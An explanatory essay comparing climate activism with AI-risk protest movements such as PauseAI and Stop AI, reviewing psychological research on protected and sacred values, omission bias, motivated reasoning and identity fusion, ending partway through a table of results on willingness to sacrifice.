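# Sacred environmental values and identity in climate activism, and the comparison with AI safety

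## What is being compared, and what openness to evidence means

Climate activism is organized public pressure on governments and companies to limit global warming. Most of it aims at mitigation, which means cutting greenhouse gas emissions, and some at adaptation, which means reducing the harm from warming. AI risk advocacy is a younger and much smaller movement that uses campaigning, lobbying and public argument to try to prevent catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. People in both movements compare the two, usually to borrow tactics, but the comparison can also serve as a warning. Some climate activists have opposed technologies that might have reduced warming or its damage, and critics blame the depth of their commitment. If the critics are right, people who campaign on AI may be prone to the same fault.

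### The climate movement

Organizations in the climate movement ask very different things of their members, so a finding about one may not apply to another.

Direct-action groups disrupt things, often illegally, to force attention. In Britain, the Camp for Climate Action, or Climate Camp, camped beside large polluters and institutions from 2006 to 2010, starting at the Drax coal-fired power station. Extinction Rebellion followed in 2018 and, according to its *About* page, brought 10,000 people onto the streets of London the next year. It wants institutions to tell the truth about the danger, the whole of society to act at once to reach net zero emissions, and a citizens' assembly to lead the government's decisions. Some members choose actions that may get them arrested, though many do not. The group was still marching in September 2026, when it called on the government to publish an unredacted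 national security assessment of the climate crisis (Extinction Rebellion, 2026). Just Stop Oil had a narrower demand, an end to new oil and gas licensing. Two of its supporters sprayed the Radcliffe Camera in Oxford with orange paint in October 2023 and received suspended sentences almost three years later (Just Stop Oil, 2026).

Fridays for Future grew out of the school strike that Greta Thunberg began outside the Swedish parliament in August 2018. Its members are mostly young and usually protest by missing school. It has tended to leave the details of policy to others and tell politicians to follow the scientists. Large environmental organizations such as Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the Sierra Club have paid staff, lawyers and policy specialists, and most of their supporters only give money. They also publish positions on particular technologies, so their views are easier to trace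 than a crowd's. Green parties compete for votes and sometimes hold office. A Green minister in a coalition has to bargain over budgets and power stations, which a protester blocking a road does not have to do.

### The campaign over AI risk

Until recently, most people who worried about catastrophe from AI worked out of public view. *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, a November 2025 article in the AI publication Transformer, described an "inside game" played by safety researchers at the leading AI companies, government officials and think tank staff. The researchers study how to keep AI systems under control. Policy organizations such as ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft proposals and brief legislators. A few senior scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, have warned the public directly.

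Protest groups came later. Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in 2023, and its present leaders, da Rui and Fournes, describe it in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. The group wants a binding international treaty to pause the development of advanced general-purpose AI. By mid-2026 it had groups in more than 15 countries and had spent less than $600,000 in total. Its largest march by then, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. PauseAI forbids its members to break the law, and da Rui and Fournes reject the label of rebels. They hold protests to show politicians how many voters care.

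Stop AI does break the law. In February 2025, members chained the front doors of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat down in front of them. Its interim leader told the local radio station KALW that the group wants a permanent global ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (*Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*, 2025). The group is tiny. Most of its members once shared a house in West Oakland, according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* (December 2025).

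These groups overlap. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reported that campaigners gathered outside Downing Street in September 2026 after a researcher at the AI company Anthropic put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, so protesters take at least some of their factual beliefs from insiders. The climate and AI movements also share people. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists two climate groups, the Sunrise Movement and Climate Defenders, as partners in a national walkout in October 2026. And a lot of opposition to AI has little to do with catastrophe. Murden (2026), *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech*, reported that hundreds of people joined a march through London on 5 December 2026. The organizers' call, Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, listed misinformation, surveillance, copyright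 and environmental damage, offered marchers a climate bloc, and did not mention extinction. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on the essay by da Rui and Fournes, guessed that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other grievances. Any account of what "AI activists" believe therefore needs to specify which of these people it means.

### The worry behind the comparison

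A movement needs people who keep working for it when the work is unpleasant and the result uncertain. Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired computer science teacher, sat in front of the chained doors at OpenAI. A jury convicted her (San Francisco District Attorney, *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering With Business After Chaining Doors*), and in August 2026 she went to jail on a 14-day sentence (Al Bawaba, *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69*). Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student, has put her degree on hold to volunteer for PauseAI (Huck, *The people fighting back against an AI future*, October 2026). Someone who reconsidered every morning whether taking part was worthwhile would often stay home, since one more person at a blockade hardly changes the odds of success. So a movement tends to keep the people who have stopped reconsidering.

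But useful evidence is often a reason to redo it. A cheaper remedy appears, or a feared technology turns out to be safer than it looked. The steadiness that kept someone at the blockade may then lead them to dismiss the evidence, and a climate activist who rejects a tool that would have limited warming has failed by their own standard. This can happen without stupidity or bad faith, which is why the worry deserves a serious answer. It also has some support from within the movement. A career climate campaigner, writing in *Notes from the other existential risk* in 2026, recalled that for years adaptation was "close to a dirty word" among colleagues, who equated it with defeatism. This is only one person's memory, but it is an admission against the campaigner's own interest.

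One reason to treat the worry as tentative for now is that cause and effect may run in the opposite direction from what critics suppose. Kaufmyn told KQED that she saw a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years, and asked what anyone who believed that would do. On her account, her commitment followed from her belief, so a link between strong commitment and strong belief would not show that the commitment had distorted the belief.

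It is also unclear whether conviction holds a movement together. Da Rui and Fournes cite the sociologist Doug McAdam's 1986 study of applicants to Freedom Summer, the dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. Those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in their social ties to other participants and their earlier experience of organizing, more than in the strength of their conviction. However, everyone who applied already believed in the cause, so the study leaves open how much conviction matters in getting people to apply. It does suggest that when activists are closed-minded, friendship may be as much a cause as principle. In the extreme case, which psychologists call identity fusion, a person feels that defending the group is defending the self.

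### Motivated reasoning

This fault is usually called motivated reasoning, the tendency to reach a conclusion more easily when one has an interest in reaching it. The interest may be financial, but it can also be a wish to stay on good terms with friends or to avoid finding out that years of work went into the wrong policy. Da Rui and Fournes pair motivated reasoning with motivated stopping, in which a person who has reached a comfortable conclusion stops looking for reasons to revise it. They have in mind politicians, such as a member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing on AI risk, mostly believes it, and then sets it aside because acting on it would require sacrifices. The campaigner who gave the briefing could have the same faults.

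In her 1990 review *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, which shaped later research, the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people can believe what suits them only if they can assemble a case that would look reasonable to a neutral observer. The bias affects which memories they recall, which studies they check closely for flaws and how much proof they ask for. It is hard to detect because a biased argument can be word for word the same as an honest one, and an observer who dislikes the conclusion has their own motive for calling it biased.

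### Three grounds for refusing

It helps to ask why someone refuses to change position on a technology or policy, regardless of how sincere or heated the refusal is. They may be relying on a false belief. They may have the facts right but weigh some value differently. Or they may be making a political judgement about what governments, companies and voters will do once the option is available.

A refusal that rests on a false factual belief counts as closure, because evidence exists that would correct the belief. Researchers can seldom tell from a survey whether the person resisted that evidence or never encountered it. A different weighting of values or a political judgement does not count as closure unless the person would hold to it against any possible evidence. Counting all such differences would class everyone who disagreed with the observer about what matters as irrational, but the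 exception is needed because almost any refusal can be redescribed as a matter of values or politics.

Suppose the government proposes a nuclear reactor on the coast, and a local climate activist opposes it.

She may say that nuclear power kills more people per unit of electricity than coal does. This factual claim is false, because coal smoke kills far more people than reactor accidents ever have. Figures for deaths per unit of electricity that include both accidents and air pollution should change her mind. If she has seen them, has no answer to them and keeps repeating the claim, she is closed to evidence on this point.

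She may instead accept all those figures and object that the reactor leaves dangerous waste to people thousands of years from now, who get none of the electricity and cannot consent. Accident statistics don't answer that objection, but other evidence bears on it: how much waste there would be, how likely a deep repository is to leak, and what would generate the electricity otherwise. If the alternative is forty years of burning gas, the same future people inherit a hotter climate, and she has to weigh one burden against the other. She can do that honestly and still oppose the reactor. But if she would oppose it even if the waste were practically harmless and the gas ruinous, she holds what psychologists call a protected value, one that a person says must not be traded off whatever the benefit. No finding about consequences could then change her mind. The test counts that as being closed to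 evidence, but this doesn't show that the value is wrong. Many people would refuse to torture a prisoner whatever the benefit, and would be proud of refusing.

Or she may think the reactor safe and its waste manageable, but oppose it because she expects it to open ten years late and use money that would have built wind farms sooner, while ministers use the promise of it to keep a coal plant running. She can test this forecast against records of how long comparable reactors took, what they cost, and whether places that ordered them then built renewables more slowly. The terms of the deal also matter, since a law that shut the coal plant on a fixed date, whether or not the reactor was built, ought to remove part of her objection. She is closed to evidence if she would treat any outcome as confirmation, taking a late reactor as proof that it was a distraction and an on-time one as proof of how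 much money the industry extracted.

In practice, people combine different grounds for a position. An activist who loses the argument about deaths and moves at once to the argument about delay may be looking for any reason that supports their position, or may have held both reasons all along. Asking beforehand how much each reason matters to them, and what would change that, would show which is true.

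### Why a steady view may be a sound one

Keeping a position after new evidence is only a weak sign of bias, because a well-supported view should be stable. Suppose two people think that the reactor would delay the closure of the coal plant. One has followed energy policy for years and is 95% sure; the other is 60% sure. A careful study then reports results that are three times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, each should divide their odds by three. The first person's odds fall from 19:1 to 19:3, or about 86%, and the second person's fall from 3:2 to 1:2, or about 33%. Both responded to the study in the same way, but only the second now thinks the claim is probably false.

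The confident person should still have lowered their confidence a little, and three more independent studies of the same strength should bring it down to 19%. Someone who stayed at 95% through all four, finding a separate fault in each, would look much more like they were engaged in motivated reasoning. But this calculation takes the initial 95% as given, and motivated reasoning may already have produced that figure.

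An organization's demand may also be steadier than its members' beliefs, for a practical reason. Da Rui and Fournes write that a movement cannot rally behind a hedged list of policies and that "it needs one clear, defensible demand". They call the pause an instrument and say that PauseAI would back a better means of preventing catastrophe if one emerged. If that is true, the pause is a political judgement and is open to revision. However, they do not specify what would count as better, and an outsider would need to know that to judge whether PauseAI had done what they say it would.

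## Protected and sacred environmental values

Many people hold protected values about parts of nature. They say that nobody should fell an old-growth forest or drive a species to extinction, whatever the benefit. Since the 1990s, psychologists have been testing how literally to take such statements.

### Values that people refuse to trade

*Protected Values* (Baron and Spranca, 1997) defines protected values as those that "resist trade-offs with other values, particularly economic values". They differ from strong preferences. A landowner who would sell a small wood only for $10 million has a strong preference for keeping it, but she would sell at that price. Her neighbour holds a protected value if he would refuse to give up his own wood for any sum, or even for a children's hospital. Both would refuse $1 million, so that offer would not show which of them holds a protected value. A person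 can also see an issue as a matter of right and wrong, which psychologists call moral conviction, and still accept some trade-offs.

Baron and Spranca thought that people with protected values are following rules about actions. A rule such as "Do not destroy forests" prohibits an act, but following it doesn't always preserve the most forest. If people refuse trade-offs because of such rules, they should also have certain other attitudes. They should show quantity insensitivity, judging the destruction of one species in a single act to be as bad as the destruction of a hundred. They should also treat the rule as binding their own conduct in particular, which philosophers call agent relativity. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, give the example of people who say they should not buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase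 would not affect any forest and someone else would buy the shares instead. People with protected values should regard the rule as a moral obligation that holds whatever a particular person thinks of it. The thought of a trade-off should also make them angry or lead them to deny that anyone needs to make it. In the five studies in *Protected Values*, resistance to trade-offs was associated with each of these properties.

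Baron and Leshner later found some of this denial in an experiment. They asked 52 people to imagine being president of the United States and having to cut one of two government programmes, such as famine relief or the protection of endangered species. Participants said that such choices can always be avoided in 23% of cases when they held protected values on both programmes, and in 12% when they held them on neither. However, in about two-thirds of the cases with two protected values, they did not call either cut immoral. People who say that a value is absolute can apparently still give some of it up when it conflicts with another absolute value.

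### Taboo and tragic trade-offs

The psychologist Philip Tetlock focused more on how other people react when someone offers a trade. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important, so that its members must not even compare it with ordinary goods. Unlike a protected value, which one person can hold alone, a sacred value needs a community that upholds it.

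Tetlock and colleagues argue that merely weighing a sacred value against money does damage, or in their phrase, "to compare is to destroy". Someone who works out what a friendship is worth in dollars shows that they are not much of a friend. Observers respond with moral outrage. They judge the offender's character harshly, feel anger or contempt, and want to punish both the offender and anyone who lets the offence pass. People who have considered such a trade themselves may try to make up for it, which Tetlock calls moral cleansing. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues report in *Attending to Moral Values* that participants in one moral cleansing experiment were more willing to sign up as organ donors after evaluating trades of human life for money.

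A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary good such as money, and a tragic trade-off sets two sacred values against each other. Tetlock and colleagues compared them using a story about a hospital director. According to *Automatic Norms*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, 228 people each read one of eight versions. The director had to choose between saving a boy called Johnny and either saving the hospital $1 million, in the taboo versions, or saving another boy, in the tragic ones. Readers disliked the director who chose the money, and disliked him more if he had found the decision slow and difficult. When he had to choose between two boys, they thought better of him for taking his time, whichever boy he chose.

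People therefore think worse of someone who deliberates carefully over a taboo trade-off, but better of someone who does so over a tragic one. A minister who openly weighs protecting a wetland against a budget may look like the hospital director considering the money. A carbon price can also look like a taboo trade-off, because it lets companies pay to pollute.

New information can change how people see a trade. Iliev and colleagues describe a study in which Tetlock told firm opponents of a market in body organs that it would operate only to save lives that would otherwise be lost, that the poor would get financial help with transplants, and that nobody would have to sell an organ out of need. Of those who had considered their objection sacred, 40% changed their minds. Some of them may have been objecting to exploitation, which the added conditions addressed.

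### How researchers measure them

Most of the experiments use a single question to identify protected values. A participant reads a phrase such as "Causing the extinction of fish species" and chooses one of three answers: they don't object to it, they find it acceptable if the benefits are great enough, or they find it unacceptable however great the benefits. Anyone who chooses the last answer counts as holding a protected value.

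Baron and Leshner gave 50 students a two-answer version. The absolute answer was chosen by 58% for cutting down all the trees in an old-growth forest, 36% for building a dam that threatens many fish with extinction, and 90% for a company dumping its trash in a river. The dam probably drew fewer absolute answers than the trash because people can easily think of a good reason to build a dam, not because they care less about extinction. When the interviewer asked for a benefit that would justify the act, 72% of those with a protected value about the dam could name one, but only 40% of those with a protected value about the trash could. Some people may therefore give an absolute answer only because they can't think of a good reason for the act.

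A later questionnaire, the Sacred Values Measure, replaces the single choice with five statements about an issue, such as safety at work. Participants rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7. The statements are, in paraphrase, that the issue is about something:

1. that we should not sacrifice, whatever the benefits;
2. that one cannot quantify with money;
3. for which a cost-benefit analysis is right;
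4. that involves inviolable issues or values;
5. on which the respondent can be flexible if the situation demands it.

Agreement with the third and fifth statements lowers the score. The scale measures degrees of reluctance that the single question misses, but a high score does not necessarily mean that someone would refuse every trade. For example, a doctor might insist that nobody can put a price on health and still routinely decide which patients to treat first.

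### The arithmetic of infinite value

Economists describe willingness to trade with the marginal rate of substitution, which is how much of one good a person needs in return for losing a little of another. If $5,000 exactly makes up for the loss of a hectare of forest, the rate is $5,000 per hectare. Write U(F, M) for how well off a person judges things to be with F hectares of forest and M dollars. The forest is protected if, for every loss x and every finite sum m,

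U(F − x, M + m) < U(F, M).

No payment is enough, so the rate is infinite.

Protected values make it hard to add up what the public values, as Baron and Leshner explain. Suppose researchers ask ten people what they would pay to save a forest. Nine say $40 and the tenth says that its value is infinite. The average is then infinite, so the tenth person's answer alone determines the result. If someone else claims infinite value for a hospital that needs the same money, the survey can't show which to fund.

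Infinite value also causes trouble for a person who only wants to protect the forest. Colyvan, Justus and Regan (2010), in *The natural environment is valuable but not infinitely valuable*, have some sympathy with the motive for assigning it, since many cost-benefit analyses undervalue nature, but think it would cripple conservation. The standard way to compare uncertain plans is by expected value, the sum of each outcome's value times its probability. Suppose the forest is worth V if it survives and nothing if it doesn't. One plan gives it a 1% chance of survival and another 99%.

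- If V is $100 million, the plans are worth 0.01 × $100 million = $1 million and 0.99 × $100 million = $99 million.
- If V is infinite, they are worth 0.01 × ∞ = ∞ and 0.99 × ∞ = ∞.

On the second calculation, doing nothing is as good as the plan that will almost certainly work, provided the forest has some chance of surviving by luck. The forest's size makes no difference either, because 10 hectares and 10,000 hectares both have infinite value. Some non-standard versions of decision theory can recover part of these distinctions, but Colyvan and colleagues judge that these theories need more development. They add that nobody behaves as if anything had infinite value. A person who did would give up any finite amount of money or well-being for the tiniest chance of getting it.

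They also distinguish infinite value from two ideas that people often confuse with it. Something has intrinsic value if its value does not depend on anyone valuing it, but that value could be small. Two things are incommensurable if neither is more valuable than the other and they are not equally valuable. An infinitely valuable good, by contrast, is easy to compare with finite goods, because it is worth more than any of them. So an activist can say that a river matters for its own sake, or that money is the wrong measure of it, without claiming that it outweighs everything else.

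Another proposal is a lexical ordering, which ranks outcomes as a dictionary ranks words. It compares options on the environment first and uses money only to break ties, just as a dictionary uses the second letter only to order words that share the first. This solves part of the problem, because it ranks saving two species above saving one, and saving one at no cost above saving one at a cost.

But lexical ranking still fails when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one plan gives a rare frog a 50% chance of survival at no cost, and another raises the chance to 50.0001% for $10 billion. Anyone who ranks the frog lexically above money has to spend the $10 billion. Money would count only when two plans gave the frog exactly the same chance, which would rarely happen. Colyvan and colleagues give a case that should bother conservationists more: if saving two species ranks lexically above saving one,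 then a tiny chance of saving two beats a guarantee of saving one.

These arguments work against a person who wants as much of the protected good as possible. They don't directly apply to someone who follows a rule such as "do not fell this forest", which is what Baron and Spranca thought people with protected values do. People can usually obey such a prohibition, but an absolute duty to act is harder to fulfil because there is always another species to save. In *Protected Values and Omission Bias as Deontological Judgments* (2009), Baron and Ritov argue that absolute values that require action are fairly rare because they could create infinite obligations.

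But risk is a problem even for the rule-follower. Almost any farm, road or wind turbine carries some small chance of harming a species. Baron and Leshner point out that if a policy with a 10% chance of losing a species is applied many times, it will lose one in about 10% of cases. The rule-follower must either forbid nearly everything or make a trade-off by deciding how much risk to accept for how much benefit.

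### Harm by acting and harm by standing by

The MIT Press Reader's *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous* gives a popular version of the case against sacred values. Such values let people skip weighing consequences, much as someone who never drinks need not ask whether they have had enough. Some evidence suggests that this makes decisions easier. In *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making*, an article in an undergraduate journal, Poliquin found that people with protected values had less difficulty judging trades between a protected good and money, and paid less attention to the amount of money.

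Ritov and Baron (1999), in *Protected values and omission bias*, used choices in which relying on a rule as a shortcut could do harm, because following it would mean losing more of what the person wants to protect. In one scenario, a dam threatens 20 species of fish with extinction. Opening it for a month each year would save them, but the change in water level would wipe out 2 species downstream. Participants say whether they would open the dam, then give the largest number of extinctions they would accept to save the 20. The researchers divide this number by 20. Someone who would accept at most 5 scores 0.25, and someone who cared only about how many species survived would accept 19 and score 0.95.

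A low score indicates omission bias, a preference for harm caused by inaction over equal or smaller harm caused by action. In all three of Ritov and Baron's experiments, people with protected values showed more omission bias. In two of the experiments, they also showed a weak tendency to disregard the number of harmful acts.

This result best fits the critics' worry. A person who keeps the dam shut lets 20 species go extinct to avoid killing off 2, and the people most likely to do so are those who say that extinction is never acceptable. But the link is modest. When Baron and Leshner repeated the test with 63 people online, the number of protected values a participant held correlated at −0.35 with the amount of harm they would accept from acting, so the values accounted for about 12% of the variation in their answers.

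People without protected values often ignore quantity as well. In *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, a review of such surveys, Baron (1997) concluded that people often judge how important a good is and disregard its quantity. Iliev and colleagues mention research in which people would pay no more to save all the lakes in Ontario than to save one. An activist who gives the same answer for a small forest and a large one may just be answering as most people do.

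A low score does not always reflect a bias, either. Tanner and Medin, in *Protected Values*, mention an unpublished study in which they found the same link and also asked people for their reasons. One scenario asked whether people would give up 100 square miles of a national park to save 1,000 square miles of similar forest from loggers. Those who declined seldom said that the act itself was forbidden. They often gave reasons that the researchers had not counted, such as that the park might have historical value or that they had a duty to defend national parks.

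### What happens when someone pushes back

Baron and Leshner ran seven experiments to test whether people would give up protected values when challenged. In one, participants tried to think of a benefit that would justify each forbidden act, such as a cure for malaria in exchange for a stretch of rainforest. Among participants challenged on only half of the items, the share of protected values fell from 48% to 34% on those items and stayed at about 46% on the rest. Across the whole experiment, participants kept 34 of the 51 protected values that the researchers challenged, including some for which they had just thought of an exception.

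Another experiment varied the size of the risk. Its 49 participants played a regulator deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The benefits ranged from cheaper farming to halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries, and the harms ranged from a rare stomach ache to the extinction of several wild species. For each combination of benefit and harm, a participant counted as having a protected value if they said that the wheat was acceptable only if there was no harm, or that it was unacceptable even then. Based on those answers, these participants should have rejected the wheat at any risk of harm. They approved it in 8% of cases when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was 1 in 10, and in 43% when the chance of harm was 1 in 10 million.

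The probability of harm mattered to people with protected values. But even at 1 in 10 million, approval was 86% where participants had no protected value, twice as high as where they had one. Iliev and colleagues therefore overstated the result when they later wrote that people with protected values behaved much like everyone else if the harm was unlikely enough.

People may treat 1 in 10 million as zero, so Baron and Leshner also varied the amount of harm, from one occurrence to 125. Among the 29 participants who had both protected and unprotected values, larger harms reduced approval for both kinds, with no significant difference in the size of the reduction. This contradicts quantity insensitivity, although a real difference could go undetected in so small a group.

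Two-thirds of protected values survived a direct challenge, so Baron and Leshner's description of them as "strong opinions, weakly held" seems to overstate how weakly people hold them. Poliquin's 76 participants, aged 25 to 72, were no easier to persuade. When they could accept specific trade-offs, such as jobs at a factory against the survival of rare species, they contradicted their protected values about 10% of the time.

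The wheat experiment also shows that a seemingly absolute refusal may rest on a prediction. In a quarter of all cases, participants agreed that allowing the wheat could lead to unacceptable approvals later. In 16%, they said allowing it would be fine if everyone could be certain it would do no harm, but that nobody could ever be certain. Evidence about regulators or the reliability of safety tests might change these participants' minds.

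No experiment of this kind can show whether such evidence would persuade them in practice. Participants in the wheat task were told to suppose that the probabilities came from the most objective source they could imagine. An activist reading a new study on reactor safety has no such guarantee and must decide whether to believe the numbers, and motivated reasoning would distort that decision most.

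### When the value demands action

Tanner and Medin suspected that omission bias was partly a product of the scenarios used to study it, since acting caused deaths in nearly all of them. They gave 78 undergraduates four environmental problems in which acting and not acting had the same expected result. In one, the director of a plant that emits 120 tons of carbon dioxide a year can install filters that are certain to reduce the amount reaching the atmosphere to 80 tons. If the director does nothing, the town may plant trees instead, with a one-third chance that none of the carbon dioxide remains and a two-thirds chance that all 120 tons do. The expected amount is 80 tons either way.

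Some participants read about the harm that would still happen, and others read about the harm avoided. Acting was the certain option for some and the gamble for others. People usually prefer a sure thing when they read about gains and a gamble when they read about losses, even if the outcomes are identical. Psychologists call this inconsistency a framing effect. The table shows how often participants chose to act.

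| Wording and result of acting | 0 or 1 protected values | 3 or 4 protected values |
|---|---|---|
| Gains, certain | 69% | 80% |
| Gains, risky | 13% | 56% |
| Losses, certain | 31% | 69% |
| Losses, risky | 69% | 58% |

Participants with many protected values were more consistent on this measure than those with few. They preferred to act in every condition, and the wording made no significant difference to their choices. Participants with few protected values reversed their preferences when the wording changed.

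The result contradicts Ritov and Baron less than it seems to, because Tanner and Medin changed the definition. They asked about things that people must always do, whereas Ritov and Baron had asked about prohibitions. Tanner and Medin's participants held a protected value if they agreed that people should take the action "no matter how small the benefits". Someone who thinks that a plant should install filters however little they achieve will choose to install them. In both studies, participants did roughly what their rule required. Both options in Tanner and Medin's scenarios were also equally good on average, so participants could follow the rule without accepting a worse expected outcome. Their consistency therefore doesn't prove that they were thinking about outcomes.

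Climate activists hold both prohibitions, such as "no new oil fields", and demands for action, such as "cut emissions now". An activist whose absolute value is a demand for action may be impatient to act in cases where Ritov and Baron would predict inaction.

### When the method of asking reverses the answer

Bartels and Medin, in *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, kept the original definition but changed how they asked about the dam. Half of their 74 undergraduates got Ritov and Baron's format, which asked whether they would open the dam and what was the largest number of extinctions they would accept. The other half answered a series of yes-or-no questions about whether they would open it if that killed 2, 6, 10, 14 or 18 species downstream. Two more scenarios, about famine relief and logging, worked the same way.

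The earlier finding held up with Ritov and Baron's format. The more protected values participants had, the less harm they would accept to prevent a greater one, with a correlation of −0.57. With the series of questions, the correlation was +0.38, meaning that participants with more protected values were more willing to sacrifice a few species, or a smaller forest, to save more. Bartels and Medin borrow the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's comparison to an heirloom. A person may refuse to sell it at any price, but if they do decide to sell, respect for the heirloom may make them hold out for the best price.

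This reversal is not well established. Each format had only about 37 participants, and neither gave a reliable difference on the famine scenario alone. Baron also objected that participants who answer yes to all five questions, or no to all of them, may simply like or dislike taking action and be ignoring the numbers. Iliev and colleagues, who include Bartels and Medin, report that Baron and Ritov failed to replicate the reversal online, and say they don't know why.

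Other experiments do support the weaker claim that the form of the question matters a lot. Iliev and colleagues describe studies in which Sachdeva and Medin asked about quantity in two logically equivalent ways. Asked whether it is less wrong for a harm to happen once than twice, people with protected values took quantity into account 38% of the time, and people without them 48%. Asked whether two occurrences are worse than one, they did so 84% and 74% of the time, respectively. Having a protected value shifted the answers by 10 percentage points, in opposite directions for the two questions, while changing one word shifted the answers of people with protected values by 46 points.

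Bartels (2008) found something similar by varying whether people could compare two decisions. Participants judged officials who either ordered a vaccination programme that would kill 480 children or let 600 die of the disease. When participants saw only one official's decision, those with protected values were less likely to approve of ordering the programme. When they saw both decisions together, people with and without protected values strongly preferred the programme, which saved more children.

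### An explanation based on attention

Iliev and colleagues try to reconcile these findings by supposing that people with protected values care more than others about both the act and its results. Because attention is limited, their answer depends on which of the two they are focusing on. They think about killing fish when the question is whether to open the dam at all, but about the total when it is how many fish the opening would kill.

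The evidence that such values capture attention is fairly good. In one experiment, participants named the colour in which each word appeared. Those who considered abortion an important issue took longer over words such as "fetus" than over words such as "river", regardless of which side they were on. In another, participants read a sentence containing an irrelevant number, then guessed what percentage of American women had had an abortion. The number influenced the guesses of people who cared little about the issue, but not of those who cared a great deal. The researchers think the topic distracted the people who cared from the number.

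That does not show that attention explains the reversals. Iliev and colleagues acknowledge that they never manipulated attention directly, and Bartels and Medin admit that their explanation risks being circular without independent evidence. If the only sign that people were attending to consequences is that they based their answers on them, any result would fit the theory.

It is also hard to reconcile with Tanner and Medin's experiment. If people with protected values follow whatever a question brings to mind, wording should affect them more than it affects other people, but Tanner and Medin found that it affected them less. Possibly this is because "40 tons avoided" and "80 tons released" both describe results, so neither wording shifts attention from results to the act. Nobody seems to have tested this.

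A further study suggests that people with a protected value about one cause still consider others. Participants chose between charity programmes that each saved some children from starvation and some species of mammal from extinction. Iliev and colleagues expected people with a protected value about only one of these causes to choose on that basis alone, and so to be unaffected by a decoy, an extra programme slightly worse than one of the others on both counts. But the decoy swayed people equally whether they had protected values about both causes, one or neither.

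### Who took part

Almost everyone in these experiments was a student or a member of the public who answered an online questionnaire for a few dollars. They risked nothing by choosing "not acceptable, however great the benefits", and probably few had friends who would have been ashamed of them for choosing otherwise. Tetlock and colleagues recruited political activists, from libertarians to Marxists, for one experiment, but it studied reactions to buying and selling things such as votes and body organs. Iliev and colleagues report that using "more" or "less" in a question also changed the answers of Palestinians who endorsed violent jihad, so wording can affect people with far more at stake than undergraduates.

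None of the experiments recruited climate activists. Iliev and colleagues suspect that a student and a Greenpeace activist who give the same answer about old-growth forest would behave very differently. They suggest that activists may already have so many facts and arguments in mind that rewording a question hardly affects them.

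## Moral conviction, group identity and identity fusion among climate activists

A student can give the same absolute answer to a question about trade-offs as a campaigner who has arranged her life around that value. Psychologists who study activists therefore also measure moral conviction, and ask whether people think of themselves as members of a movement and whether they feel at one with it.

### Conviction, identification and fusion

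In *Why True Believers Make the Ultimate Sacrifice*, Martel, Buhrmester and colleagues (2021) used five questions to measure moral conviction, the sense that an issue is a matter of right and wrong rather than preference or convention. One was how closely people's feelings about gun control are connected to their "core moral beliefs and convictions". Unlike a sacred value, a moral conviction does not depend on a community. For example, Americans with a moral conviction against torture kept that conviction when faced with a majority that supported torturing suspected terrorists.

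Martel and colleagues expect moral convictions to rule out compromise, but none of their questions are about compromise. A campaigner could therefore get the highest score and still accept a weak climate bill as better than none.

Social identification is how much people see themselves as members of a group. Surveys measure it with statements such as "I identify with members of the climate protest movement". In social identity theory, which has shaped most psychological research on protest, people who act for a group set aside what is particular about themselves and think of themselves as typical members.

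In identity fusion, a person feels at one with a group or cause but keeps a strong sense of being an individual. *How identity fusion predicts extreme pro-group orientations* (Varmann, Kruse and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments in which researchers reminded people of either their personal or their group identity. Both reminders increased extreme behaviour for the group by the same amount among fused people, but the reminder of personal identity made no significant difference among everyone else.

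Researchers often measure fusion with pictures. *Why care for humanity?* (Reinhardt and Whitehouse, 2024) used five, each showing one circle for the self and another for the group. Participants chose the picture that best described their relationship with the group, and their choice was scored from 1 for the least overlap to 5 for the most. The main alternative is a set of seven statements, such as "I am one with my country" and "I make my country strong". Researchers can replace the country with any other group or cause.

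The devoted-actor model combines identity fusion with sacred values. As the anthropologist Atran describes it in *What Sustains Wars* (2025), devoted actors hold values they will not bargain over and are fused with a group that shares those values. They see a threat to the values as a threat to the group, and feel a threat to the group as a threat to themselves, so rewards and punishments have little effect on them. Atran's example is the Spartans at Thermopylae, who in legend refused a generous Persian offer and fought until they were all dead.

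Atran uses the model to explain wars and insurgencies. A climate activist would fit it if she refused any amount of compensation for a new oil field, was fused with her movement, and was therefore willing to go to prison.

### Six studies of willingness to sacrifice

Under the devoted-actor model, sacred values should make the most difference among people who are also fused. Martel and colleagues tested this in six online studies of gun control and abortion, with 1,272 participants after exclusions. Participants said which side they were on and completed measures of sacred values, moral conviction and fusion. They then rated statements about fighting and dying for their side, such as "I would sacrifice my life if it advanced my position on gun control".

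The researchers entered all three kinds of commitment into one regression, which estimates how each relates to willingness to sacrifice when the other two stay the same. The table gives the result for fusion. A coefficient of 0.18 means that people who scored one point higher on fusion scored 0.18 points higher on willingness to sacrifice, with both measured on seven-point scales.

| Study | Issue and country | Participants | Coefficient for fusion | Other significant predictors |
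|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gun control, US | 291 | 0.18 | Sacred values (0.08) |
| 2 | Gun control, US | 108 | 0.37 | None |
| 3 | Gun control, US | 113 | 0.14 (p = 0.054) | None |
| 4 | Abortion, US | 275 | 0.29 | None |
| 5 | Abortion, US | 288 | 0.35 | Moral conviction (0.24) |
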